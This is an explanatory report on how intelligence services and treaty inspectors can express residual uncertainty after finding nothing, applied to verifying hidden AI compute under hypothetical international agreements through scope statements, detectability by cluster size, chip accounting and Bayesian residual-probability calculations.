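# Expressing residual uncertainty in intelligence and verification judgments

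## What a report of "nothing found" has to tell its reader

Intelligence agencies and treaty inspectors regularly look for things that a government would prefer to hide, such as an undeclared uranium plant or a leftover stock of nerve agent. Often they find nothing and have to report that to a minister or a legislature. Such a report is called a negative finding. Some negative findings come from national intelligence services, and others come from inspectorates, which are international bodies with a legal mandate to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the inspectorate for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the one for chemical weapons. In this report, "verifier" means either an intelligence service or an inspectorate.

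When a search finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the search missed something. The result alone does not show which, and the reader still has to decide what to do. The report's writer knows facts that would help, such as where the searchers went, how well their instruments work and how the state has behaved in the past. It is difficult to convey these facts so that even someone reading quickly will understand them.

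### Hidden AI compute

AI compute is a newer target of searches. It consists of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 MW, as much as several thousand homes, so a cluster of that size is an industrial site with a large power supply and a cooling plant.

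Proposals for international rules on AI rely on these chips because large-scale AI work needs thousands of them for months, and chips are easier to count than software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. Its scheme therefore checks that states use their declared computing as they claim and that no undeclared use is going on. The second check includes showing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips, since inspecting declared sites achieves little if the forbidden work is running somewhere else. The verifier can compare a declared list of large clusters with what is found in the country, and any large cluster missing from the list is a violation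 regardless of how it is used.

No agreement of this kind appears to be in force as of October 2026. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) uses a hypothetical pact between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance.

Suppose State B has agreed to declare every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents and has handed over its list. A verifier has spent a year looking for undeclared clusters above that size and has found none. A secret cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents would break no rule, so it would not make the finding wrong. What should the verifier write?

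### Four statements that sound alike

At least four different sentences could come out of that year's work, and a hurried reader will hear them as one.

| Statement | What it is about | Who is placed to make it |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not find it" | What happened during the search | Inspectors, and the people who collect intelligence |
| "Our search would probably have found it" | The power of the search | Technical analysts who know the methods and their gaps |
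| "It probably does not exist" | State B's territory | Analysts who weigh the search together with everything else they know |
| "The state complies" | State B's conduct, set against the text of the agreement | Governments, or a body that the agreement empowers to decide |

Inspectors who walked through forty buildings can report from direct observation what was in them. It is harder to establish whether the search would have caught a hidden cluster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that an outside state could use without permission, along with a way to evade each. For example, infrared satellites can detect waste heat, but the owner can pump the heat into a lake. Power data can reveal a large load, unless the data center sits inside a power plant. An analyst who claims that the search would probably have worked is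 therefore also claiming that State B did not use these evasions, or used them badly. That claim is easier to support for a huge cluster than for one just over the threshold.

A hidden cluster can be unlikely to exist even when the search for it was weak. A country that has never obtained AI chips in large numbers probably has no such cluster, whether or not anyone has looked. But if customs officers caught State B smuggling 50,000 chips last spring and nobody knows where the chips went, a hidden cluster may still be more likely than not, even after a careful search finds nothing.

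A judgment about compliance also covers the agreement's other obligations. State B could have no hidden cluster and still be in breach because it turned inspectors away. Inspectorates sometimes come close to stating compliance, as when the IAEA draws its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. But governments usually make the judgment in the last line of the table.

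The United States made these statements separately when it reported on New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026. Russia had stopped allowing inspections and, from February 2023, stopped sending data. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, the State Department wrote that it "cannot certify" Russian compliance. That judgment needed no secret intelligence, since Russia had refused the inspections openly. The Department was also "unable to make a determination" about whether Russia had kept to the warhead cap. It nevertheless assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, and added that Russia may have exceeded the cap by a small number for parts of the year.

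The statement is carefully drafted, but readers will misread it if they remember only "cannot certify" and suppose that Russia had exceeded the cap, or remember only "high confidence" and suppose that it had stayed below. The Department did not define "large-scale" or "small" in the public text, so an outsider cannot tell where the high confidence stops. The Department also acknowledged that resumed inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the number.

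### What can be seen, and whether that is enough

This wording reflects an older American distinction between monitoring judgments, which concern what the United States can see and how well, and verification judgments, which concern whether that is enough. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* describes monitoring as gathering relevant information and verification as judging compliance at the political level, but then uses the two words interchangeably, so the terms alone don't reliably show which idea is meant. In the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the process has three steps. Monitoring systems collect data, analysts turn the data into a picture that remains unclear in places, and political leaders decide whether the picture shows compliance and whether the unclear parts pose an unacceptable risk. The Research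 Service calls the last step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

In 2010 the intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, on how well they could monitor the New START treaty. In *New START Treaty*, a speech she gave as chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, Feinstein (2010) recalled that her committee had followed up with more than 70 written questions. The State Department separately assessed whether the treaty was verifiable. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the law requires such an assessment, signed by the Secretary of State, with every treaty that a president submits. The Secretary of Defense added a letter on whether Russian cheating would matter militarily. In *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations accepted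 that it would "still be difficult to determine with certainty" how many deployed warheads Russia had, but concluded that the treaty was "effectively verifiable".

Those two findings are compatible because of what "effectively" means. The committee quoted Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who said verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By this standard, a blind spot is tolerable if no violation it could hide would be militarily significant. At a hearing, Senator John McCain asked what the point of a treaty is if cheating would have no consequences (The Washington Times, 2010).

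An earlier case is closer to State B's because it concerned undeclared objects. When the Senate considered the original START treaty, the Director of Central Intelligence told senators that his agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" Soviet figures for missiles in storage, and that some undeclared missiles might sit at unidentified sites. But he put an upper limit on the doubt by judging that the Soviets had not kept a large-scale program to store several hundred or more. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) records this exchange and complains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had declined to say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant. The committee would have liked that figure, preferably before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios. Without it, nobody could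 tell whether a limit of "several hundred" was reassuring or alarming. Likewise, a verifier in State B needs its government to state, before the search results come in, how much hidden compute would matter.

Separating the two kinds of judgment does not produce agreement. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010), who had run verification at the State Department under George W. Bush, worked through much the same questions as the Senate committee: how much can the United States detect, and is that good enough given the other side's record and its own ability to respond? She concluded that New START was not effectively verifiable. Part of her disagreement was factual, since she thought American satellites were no longer up to the job. Much of the rest was about how much risk to accept from a country that, in her view, had violated every agreement it had made with the United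 States. A reader can weigh that second disagreement only if the account of what the satellites can see is separate from the verdict.

Mohr (1979) reported in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* that the Senate's intelligence committee had assessed the monitoring of SALT II, an earlier arms treaty with the Soviet Union, but left each senator to decide whether the monitoring was adequate. A Senate source told him that the committee's text did not use the word "verification".

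### The terms, with a mouse

A woman hears scratching behind her kitchen wall and thinks there is a one-in-five chance she has a mouse. She sets traps for a week and catches nothing. How likely should she now think it is that she has a mouse?

Her one in five is the *prior probability*, the probability she gave to a mouse before the search. The *detection probability* is the chance that her traps would have caught a mouse within the week, had there been one. If it is 75%, then out of a hundred kitchens like hers, twenty have a mouse, and the traps catch fifteen of those mice and miss five. That leaves 85 kitchens with empty traps, and five of those kitchens have a mouse. Her *residual probability*, the probability that there is a mouse after a search that found nothing, is five in 85, or about 6%.

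People easily confuse the 75%, which is how reliably the traps detect pests, with the 6%, which is the chance that the kitchen has any. The difference matters because the 6% also depends on her initial estimate. If she had found droppings and started at 90%, the same empty traps would have left her at about 69%.

*Likelihood* is how probable it is that a statement is true. American intelligence analysts express it in standard phrases set by Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). A *confidence level* is a rating, usually low, moderate or high, of how solid the basis for a judgment is. If the woman's 75% comes from years of catching mice in that kitchen, she can hold her 6% with high confidence. If she read the 75% on the box, the answer is still 6%, but her confidence should be low.

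The senators who studied New START reasoned the same way without the arithmetic. They wrote that repeated inspections that find no problem make it more likely that there is no problem. They noted that under the original START treaty this inference had grown stronger with more inspections and was stronger for larger feared violations, which is a point about detection probability. They also thought Russia unlikely to risk being caught in a major violation unless the odds of discovery were quite low. That is a prior, and a critic who distrusts Russia more will reach a different answer from the same inspections.

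### Too much comfort, or too little to act on

The verifier in State B can fail its reader in two opposite ways, one of which is false assurance. The verifier writes that it found no undeclared AI compute, the minister takes this to mean there is none, and the government stops looking. DeSutter thought this made a weakly verified treaty worse than it need be, because leaders who do not understand how weak the checks are get a "false sense of security" and pursue their other protections with less urgency. State B's partners could hold back their own AI projects while State B trains a large model in a building that nobody visited.

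The opposite error is to bury the finding in caveats. A report can truthfully say that State B might have built underground, used older chips, or spread its hardware over many small sites, and that the verifier cannot exclude any of these. But the same is true of every country in every year, so a minister who reads it learns nothing about whether this search was a good one. Such caveats also help anyone who wants the agreement to fail. Daley recalls the long argument over banning underground nuclear tests, in which opponents seized on the possibility of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The technique was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents could choose the most permissive assumptions and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.

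A caveat is worth including when it changes what the reader should believe or do. "The verifier cannot rule out undeclared compute in State B" changes neither, because it was just as true before the search began.

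## Defining what was searched for and what could have been missed

Most caveats that meet this standard are facts about the search, such as how large a cluster the verifier was looking for and which sites it could not enter. The verifier can collect them in a short paragraph, called a scope statement, before it judges how likely a hidden cluster is. For State B, the scope statement might read:

> From January to December we searched the mainland of State B for undeclared clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and found none. We counted chips in separate buildings as one cluster if one organisation controlled them. We examined satellite images of the whole mainland, obtained electricity records from four of the six grid operators, interviewed data center staff and inspected 31 sites. State B refused us access to two military bases. In judging how well the search worked, we assume State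 B would have tried to hide such a cluster.

Each detail is there because someone will misread "we found none" without it.

### What counts as a cluster

If the verifier leaves out the size, a minister may think that the finding also rules out a permitted cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents. The word "cluster" needs a definition too, because developers can train one AI model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to become practical at large scale. In their example, twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one site with 100,000. They think a state determined to break an agreement could afford to split the work this way even if it added 30% to the cost. If "cluster" means the chips in one building, State B could run all twenty sites without exceeding its limit. Baker and colleagues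 close this gap by counting chips as one cluster whenever a single entity controls them, wherever they are. But a verifier that adopts their definition and looks only for large buildings could miss a cluster spread across smaller sites, even though its report covers such clusters.

The unit used to define a search can also mislead. Satellite images and power records give clues about a site's megawatts, not its chips, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 40,000 if refitted with new chips in three years. A verifier that keeps searching for 10 MW sites is therefore looking for clusters with more and more computing power, even if its scope statement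 still lists 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Where, when and how the verifier looked

State B could rent a large cluster in a neighbouring country that never signed the agreement. A search of State B's mainland would miss it, but someone who reads only "no undeclared compute" will assume that the verifier checked abroad too.

The dates of a search matter because a clean result loses value over time. Satellite images from March cannot show a building that State B finished in June. How quickly the result loses value depends on whether new chips can still reach hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that if the verifier tracks every new chip from the factory onwards, a hidden cluster can only contain chips that were already in circulation when the agreement began. One thorough search at the start might then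 be enough. If some new chips still escape tracking, the verifier has to keep searching.

The scope statement should name the search methods used, because each works only for certain sizes of cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates eleven methods by the size of cluster they could help an international verifier find. It rates satellite and aerial images as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use at 100. Power monitoring is rated of no use at 1,000, while whistleblower programs are rated very useful down to 16. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results, but they show why "none found" after a year of studying satellite images is a different finding from "none found" after a year of interviewing staff as well.

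State B has some control over which methods the verifier can use. Satellites need no permission, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, but aircraft need access to airspace and power monitoring needs help from the utilities. State B can also refuse access to sites. If the verifier asked to inspect 33 sites and State B refused two of them, "We inspected 31 sites and found nothing" makes the search sound more thorough than it was, because it omits that State B chose which sites to exclude.

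A refusal can itself be evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But a state may have innocent reasons to refuse. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspecting every medium or large data center would mean letting foreigners into those that run a government's classified networks. The scope statement should therefore record what the verifier asked for and what it got, and the judgment that follows should interpret the refusal.

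### How small a cluster can a search find?

Different estimates of detectability apply depending on whether the owner is assumed to be hiding the cluster. The table starts with the easier case, in which the owner makes no effort to hide it. It combines the assessments of Koopmanschap and Barten with those of Scher and colleagues. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to train a model using 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Developers used slightly more operations than that for models near the state of the art in 2025.

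| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How easy it is to find if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy, because of its physical size and power draw | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Just over a day |
| 1,000 | Much harder, because its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | Very hard, because it fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive exterior | About 4 months |
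| 16 | Likely to be challenging by any method | 2 years |

Sites with fewer than 10,000 H100s are much harder to detect, mainly because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use smaller air-cooled units, which are common on ordinary buildings. Power use is also less distinctive at smaller sites. Even a steady 10 MW load is not enough to identify an AI site, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock.

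The 10,000 figure is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single open analysis, which tested a classifier on satellite images. The test shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller sites may be detectable too, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this is a judgment, so it only weakly supports the figure.

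A state that is breaking an agreement will presumably try to hide the breach, so the table is too optimistic for State B. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that under active concealment nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they do not claim full confidence even at that size. They also say they have not investigated concealment in depth and are very uncertain about what a determined state could do.

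State B's limit of 10,000 is at the bottom of this doubtful range. If the verifier writes that it found "no clusters above 10,000", readers will think the assurance is as strong at 12,000 as at 200,000, when it is much weaker. It would be better for the verifier to split the finding by size, writing that a cluster above 100,000 would have been difficult to hide from this search, but that the search could have missed a well-hidden cluster between 10,000 and 100,000. The Director of Central Intelligence split his judgment on undeclared Soviet missiles in much the same way.

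### Counting chips instead of buildings

A verifier can also work out from the chip supply how large a hidden cluster could be. A cluster needs chips, and only a few companies make them. If the verifier knows how many chips exist and subtracts those it can account for, the remainder is the most that any hidden cluster could contain, however well State B hides its buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten try this for the whole world using Epoch AI's figures. Of about 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. On this reasoning, no hidden cluster could have more than about a million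 chips.

That ceiling is a hundred times State B's limit, and it is also rough. The last step, from 4.5 million to about one million, rests on what further tracing is expected to achieve, not on an actual count. A bigger problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or some 3 million. If a company is helping its government hide a cluster, the chips in it may well be among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to owners. A verifier that doesn't trust the owners would subtract only the chips it can locate, which would raise the ceiling from about one million to about 17 million. That higher number is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and worked from public sources.

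State B's partners need a chip count for State B alone, and smuggling makes a national count harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. The difference between those two figures is enough chips for dozens of clusters above State B's limit.

Small percentage errors matter too. Suppose sales and customs records suggest that 600,000 H100-equivalents have entered State B, give or take 5%, and inspectors have counted 570,000 at declared sites. The shortfall is 30,000, but the estimate could be off by 30,000 in either direction, so anywhere from zero to 60,000 chips could be missing. 60,000 would be enough for five clusters above the limit.

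Much of that shortfall may have an innocent explanation. State B does not have to declare clusters of 10,000 or fewer chips, so the inspectors' count would leave out chips in universities and small companies even if State B followed every rule. The verifier should state that 60,000 is a ceiling, not an estimate of how many chips are hidden, because readers will remember the larger number.

### When the legal limit is smaller than the search can find

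State B's limit of 10,000 roughly matches what satellites can find when nobody is hiding anything, but many proposed limits do not. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI compute, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of these restrict processing speed, which can be converted into H100s by assuming that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the rate implied by the training times in the table above. On that assumption, the proposal by Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above roughly 100 H100s and impose a ban above roughly 10,000. Aguirre's would require a licence above roughly 1,000 and impose a ban above roughly 100,000. A satellite search could help check either ban but could do little to check either licensing rule.

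Scher and colleagues propose an even lower threshold. Their draft agreement would require every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. They chose 16 partly because a set that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals, and partly because it would take two years to reach the amount of training the agreement bans. They also thought a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

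Suppose State B had signed that agreement instead, and the verifier had done the same search with the same result. The secret cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents, which was legal before, would now be more than 500 times the limit, and satellites might well miss it. Readers could still learn something about very large sites from the search, but almost nothing about whether State B was keeping to the limit of 16. A scope statement therefore needs to give both the smallest cluster the search could reliably find and the largest the agreement allows. If the verifier gives only the legal limit, readers will assume that the search could reliably find any cluster above it.

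How much this gap matters depends on what small clusters can do. Scher and colleagues note that a relatively small number of facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, so a search for large sites covers most of the computing power. Their plan starts monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and allows about two years to reach the smallest ones. They also think training on 16 H100s probably poses little risk, provided the agreement also restricts AI research.

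Small clusters are harder to dismiss when the activity being searched for is research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites Barnett's finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the prominent models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he did not set out to analyse the question.

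The gap is also likely to widen. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. After two years, work that once took 10,000 H100s would take about 1,100, so smaller clusters come to matter. Meanwhile, more efficient chips let a 10 MW site run an ever larger cluster, which raises the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. A scope statement that was reassuring one year may be much less so two years later, even if the verifier repeats the same search.

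### Could anyone rule out hidden compute?

Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful that states could eventually become confident that nobody has a large hidden cluster, meaning one with thousands of chips. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a state could clearly evade them even if the verifier used them well. One of their main proposals is to check random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody could quietly gather thousands of them. They would also rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, since large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4.

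Baker and colleagues identify most of the weak points in these proposals themselves. They say it is unclear how well the personnel-based methods work, and they expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. They also accept that some doubt will always remain, and suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence. That may be enough for some governments, but a government that regards a single hidden cluster as a grave danger will probably want more.

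Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about finding buildings. They think a state that had the chips could spread them across many 5,000-chip sites and probably hide each one. Such a site draws about 6 MW, and hundreds of existing data centers draw more than 10 MW. Most data centers also have nothing to do with AI, so inspectors would spend much of their time in irrelevant ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, but they also advise monitoring data center construction.

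Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is feasible, and they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as its limits get lower. The disagreement is therefore mostly about chips sold before tracking began. Baker and colleagues call these chips a challenge but think verifiers could trace many of them retroactively. Scher and colleagues would start from manufacturers' sales records, because they think even a classified government program probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. They concede that this may not be enough if a state sabotages the count on its own territory. Time helps verifiers a little, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But better algorithms will make the surviving untracked chips more useful, and every year without an agreement adds more untracked chips.

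The verifier in State B should therefore report the search for sites and the count of chips as separate results. "We found no undeclared cluster" and "up to 60,000 chips may be missing" can both be true. A minister who hears only the first will worry too little, while hearing only the second may lead to a false accusation that State B is hiding chips.

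## Turning a clean search into a probability

After reading the scope statement, a minister knows what the verifier looked for in State B and will next ask how likely it is that a hidden cluster exists anyway. As in the mouse example, the answer depends on the prior probability and the detection probability.

Suppose there was a 30% chance that State B had a hidden cluster of just over 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the search had a 60% chance of finding a cluster of that size. Of 1,000 countries in State B's position, 300 would have a cluster, and the search would find 180 of these and miss 120. The other 700 would have no cluster. The verifier would therefore report a clean result in 820 countries, and 120 of those, or 14.6%, would have a hidden cluster.

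The same steps work for any values. If *p* is the prior probability and *d* is the detection probability, then:

> residual probability = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that a cluster exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that no cluster exists, which gives the total probability of finding nothing.

This formula applies to a search without false alarms, meaning the verifier never reports a cluster where there is none. That is a fair simplification if inspectors visit every suspicious building before anyone writes the report, because racks of AI chips are hard to mistake for something else at close range. It is a poor one if suspicions remain unresolved. For example, if satellite images show unexplained cooling towers on one of the two military bases that State B closed to inspectors, the verifier has a lead it could not follow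 and should not treat the result as "nothing found".

### State B's numbers

The table applies the formula to three cluster sizes and three priors. The detection probabilities are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but they follow the general pattern that smaller clusters are harder to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Detection probability | Residual if the prior is 1% | Residual if the prior is 10% | Residual if the prior is 30% | Likelihood ratio |
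|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 10 |
| Just over 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 14.6% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 27.8% | 1.1 |

A cluster of 1,000 would be legal in State B, but the bottom row shows that under a stricter agreement, the same search would lower a minister's starting probability of 30% only to 27.8%.

A low residual probability can come from a low prior rather than a good search. The nearly useless search for small clusters leaves a residual of 0.9% when the prior is 1%, while the much better search for very large clusters leaves 4.1% when the prior is 30%. Someone who sees only the two residuals will think the search for small clusters was more thorough.

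The likelihood ratio in the last column avoids this problem because it describes the search alone. It is the probability of a clean result if there is no cluster, divided by the probability of a clean result if there is one. A clean result is certain if there is no cluster and 40% likely if there is a cluster of just over 10,000, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5. Dividing the prior odds of a cluster by this ratio gives the odds after a clean search. A prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.2 to 7, which is a probability of 14.6%, as before.

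The last few percentage points of detection probability also affect the ratio most. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 only moves the ratio from 1.1 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 moves it from 10 to 100. A verifier that claims near-perfect detection therefore needs very strong evidence for that claim.

State B's partners will probably want one figure covering forbidden clusters of all sizes. Suppose the prior is 10%, made up of a 2% chance of a cluster of 100,000 and an 8% chance of one just over 10,000. After the clean search, the total falls to about 3.6%, of which only 0.2 percentage points come from the large cluster. The large cluster's share of the total has dropped from a fifth to about a seventeenth. If the verifier publishes only the total, it hides the most useful part of the result, that nearly all the remaining probability is for clusters close to the limit.

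An agreement that sets a confidence target should also specify which probability the target refers to. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence, which could be turned into a target in two ways. If the target is a residual probability of at most 10%, a government with a prior of 10% has met it before any search. If the target is a detection probability of at least 90%, the verifier has to search, but a government with a prior of 60% would still be left with a residual probability of 13% after finding nothing.

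### Where the detection probability comes from

One way to estimate the detection probability is to break the search into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a satellite is certain to photograph the site, an analyst has an 80% chance of flagging it as a possible data center, State B has a 90% chance of letting inspectors in, and the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding the chips once inside. The search then has a 68% chance of finding the chips.

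Breaking the search down like this makes its weak steps harder to overlook. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. An analyst can respond by flagging almost every large building, which makes the flagging step less likely to miss a data center but gives inspectors far more buildings than they can visit. The detection probability then depends mainly on how many visits they can make.

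The calculation can also include the two closed military bases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that State B, if it had a hidden cluster, would have put it on one of those bases, where the search could not have found it. A search that catches 60% of clusters elsewhere then catches only 48% overall. The refusal itself is also evidence. If a state with a hidden cluster would refuse access to bases like these 90% of the time, and an innocent state 60% of the time, the refusal multiplies the odds of a hidden cluster by 1.5. With a prior of 30%, the two adjustments raise the residual probability from 14.6% to about 25%. The inputs are invented, and another analyst might think that innocent states refuse just as often as guilty ones. But an analyst who writes the inputs down has to defend them, and readers don't have to guess how much the refusal matters, as they would if the analyst wrote only that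 "State B refused access to two military bases."

### What a perfect test score is worth

A verifier can also test its method on data centers it already knows about. Joshua Clymer did this in 2025 with the classifier behind the 10,000 H100-equivalent estimate. The classifier sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

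Putting this 100% into the formula would be a mistake, because the residual probability would be zero whatever the prior, and the verifier would be claiming that a hidden cluster above 10 MW is impossible. How strong a conclusion the score supports depends on how many sites were in the test. If there were only three, a mediocre classifier might easily have classified them all correctly.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) dealt with this problem in a medical journal, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They asked how risky a procedure might still be when none of the patients so far has come to harm. The same reasoning works for a search method that has never missed. If its true detection probability is *d*, the chance of finding 20 sites out of 20 is *d* multiplied by itself 20 times. For a *d* of 0.8, that is about 1%, so a perfect score would have been a remarkable piece of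 luck. For a *d* of 0.86, it is about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, 20 hits in 20 trials therefore show with 95% confidence only that the detection probability is above about 0.86. (This "95% confidence" describes a statistical procedure and has nothing to do with an analyst's low, moderate or high confidence level.)

| Sites found, with none missed | Detection probability is above (at 95% confidence) |
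|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.99 |

When more than about 20 trials produce no misses, the rule of three approximates the highest plausible miss rate as 3 divided by the number of trials. For 60 trials, that is 3/60, or 5%.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, so a method that found 20 sites out of 20 probably has a detection probability somewhat above 0.86. A cautious reader still needs the limit. With a prior of 30%, a detection probability of 0.86 leaves a residual of 5.7%, whereas the raw score would give zero.

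Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW Clymer's classifier got right, so a reader cannot work out the bound. Five would be compatible with the classifier missing nearly half of all such sites, while sixty would be much stronger evidence that it misses few.

The four misses are also weaker evidence than they seem. A method that found half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time, so the test does not prove that small sites are invisible. It also does not show where detection starts to fail. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, and the largest of those drew 3.2 MW, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The method could start working at 4 MW or at 9. This gap is inconvenient because it lies just below State B's limit, which corresponds to roughly 10 MW.

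### Why known sites are a poor test

Even three hundred perfect trials would only show how well the method finds sites like those in the test. The sites researchers know about are the ones that were easy to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centers describes staff searching published satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. When that fails, they use AI tools to search for documents, such as permits, that give a more precise address. A hidden site would probably have no public permit, and its owner might bury the generators or put a roof over the cooling equipment.

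Some datacenter owners help searchers by publicly discussing their sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note concluding that 110,000 chips were operational at one site, based partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Elon Musk's tweets. Testing a search method on sites like this can show that it works when owners aren't hiding anything, but sites that owners try to conceal may be harder to find.

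A fairer test would use sites that somebody had tried to hide. For example, a government that supports the agreement could disguise a few of its own data centers and see whether analysts who did not know the locations could find them. This would be expensive, and the test's value would still depend on the disguises being as good as State B's. But the verifier might learn more about its detection probability from ten such trials than from a hundred trials on sites that appear in press releases.

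The score used in the formula should also be a detection probability, which here means the share of real data centers that a model finds. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising infrastructure in satellite data, instead reports F1 scores, which combine that share with the share of the model's alerts that are correct. When researchers added only a simple classifier on top of each of several AI models, the best model scored 0.51 at identifying data centers, while a baseline using random features scored 0.29. A model could score 0.51 by finding every data center and raising about two false alarms for each one, or by finding only about a third of them and raising no false alarms. A verifier that put 0.51 into the formula could therefore be wrong by a wide margin in either direction. False alarms matter separately because they determine how many innocent buildings the inspectors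 will have to visit.

The verifier should report the detection probability as a range and use that range to calculate a range for the residual probability. For clusters just over 10,000, it might write that the search had a 30% to 80% chance of success. With a prior of 10%, the residual probability would be between about 2% and 7%. The verifier should also say whether the detection range comes from the judgment of people who know the method or from tests, and if from tests, on what kind of site.

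### When the method might not work at all

A range like this can still leave out the most important doubt, which is that the method might fail badly against State B in particular. Suppose the verifier's tests suggest a detection probability of 0.95. The analysts think there is an 80% chance that the tests are a good guide and a 20% chance that State B has found a way to hide a cluster from most of the verifier's methods, which would lower the detection probability to 0.3.

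The average miss rate is then 0.8 × 5% plus 0.2 × 70%, or 18%, more than three times the 5% estimated from the tests. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 5.6, and with a prior of 30%, the residual probability rises from 2.1% to 7.2%.

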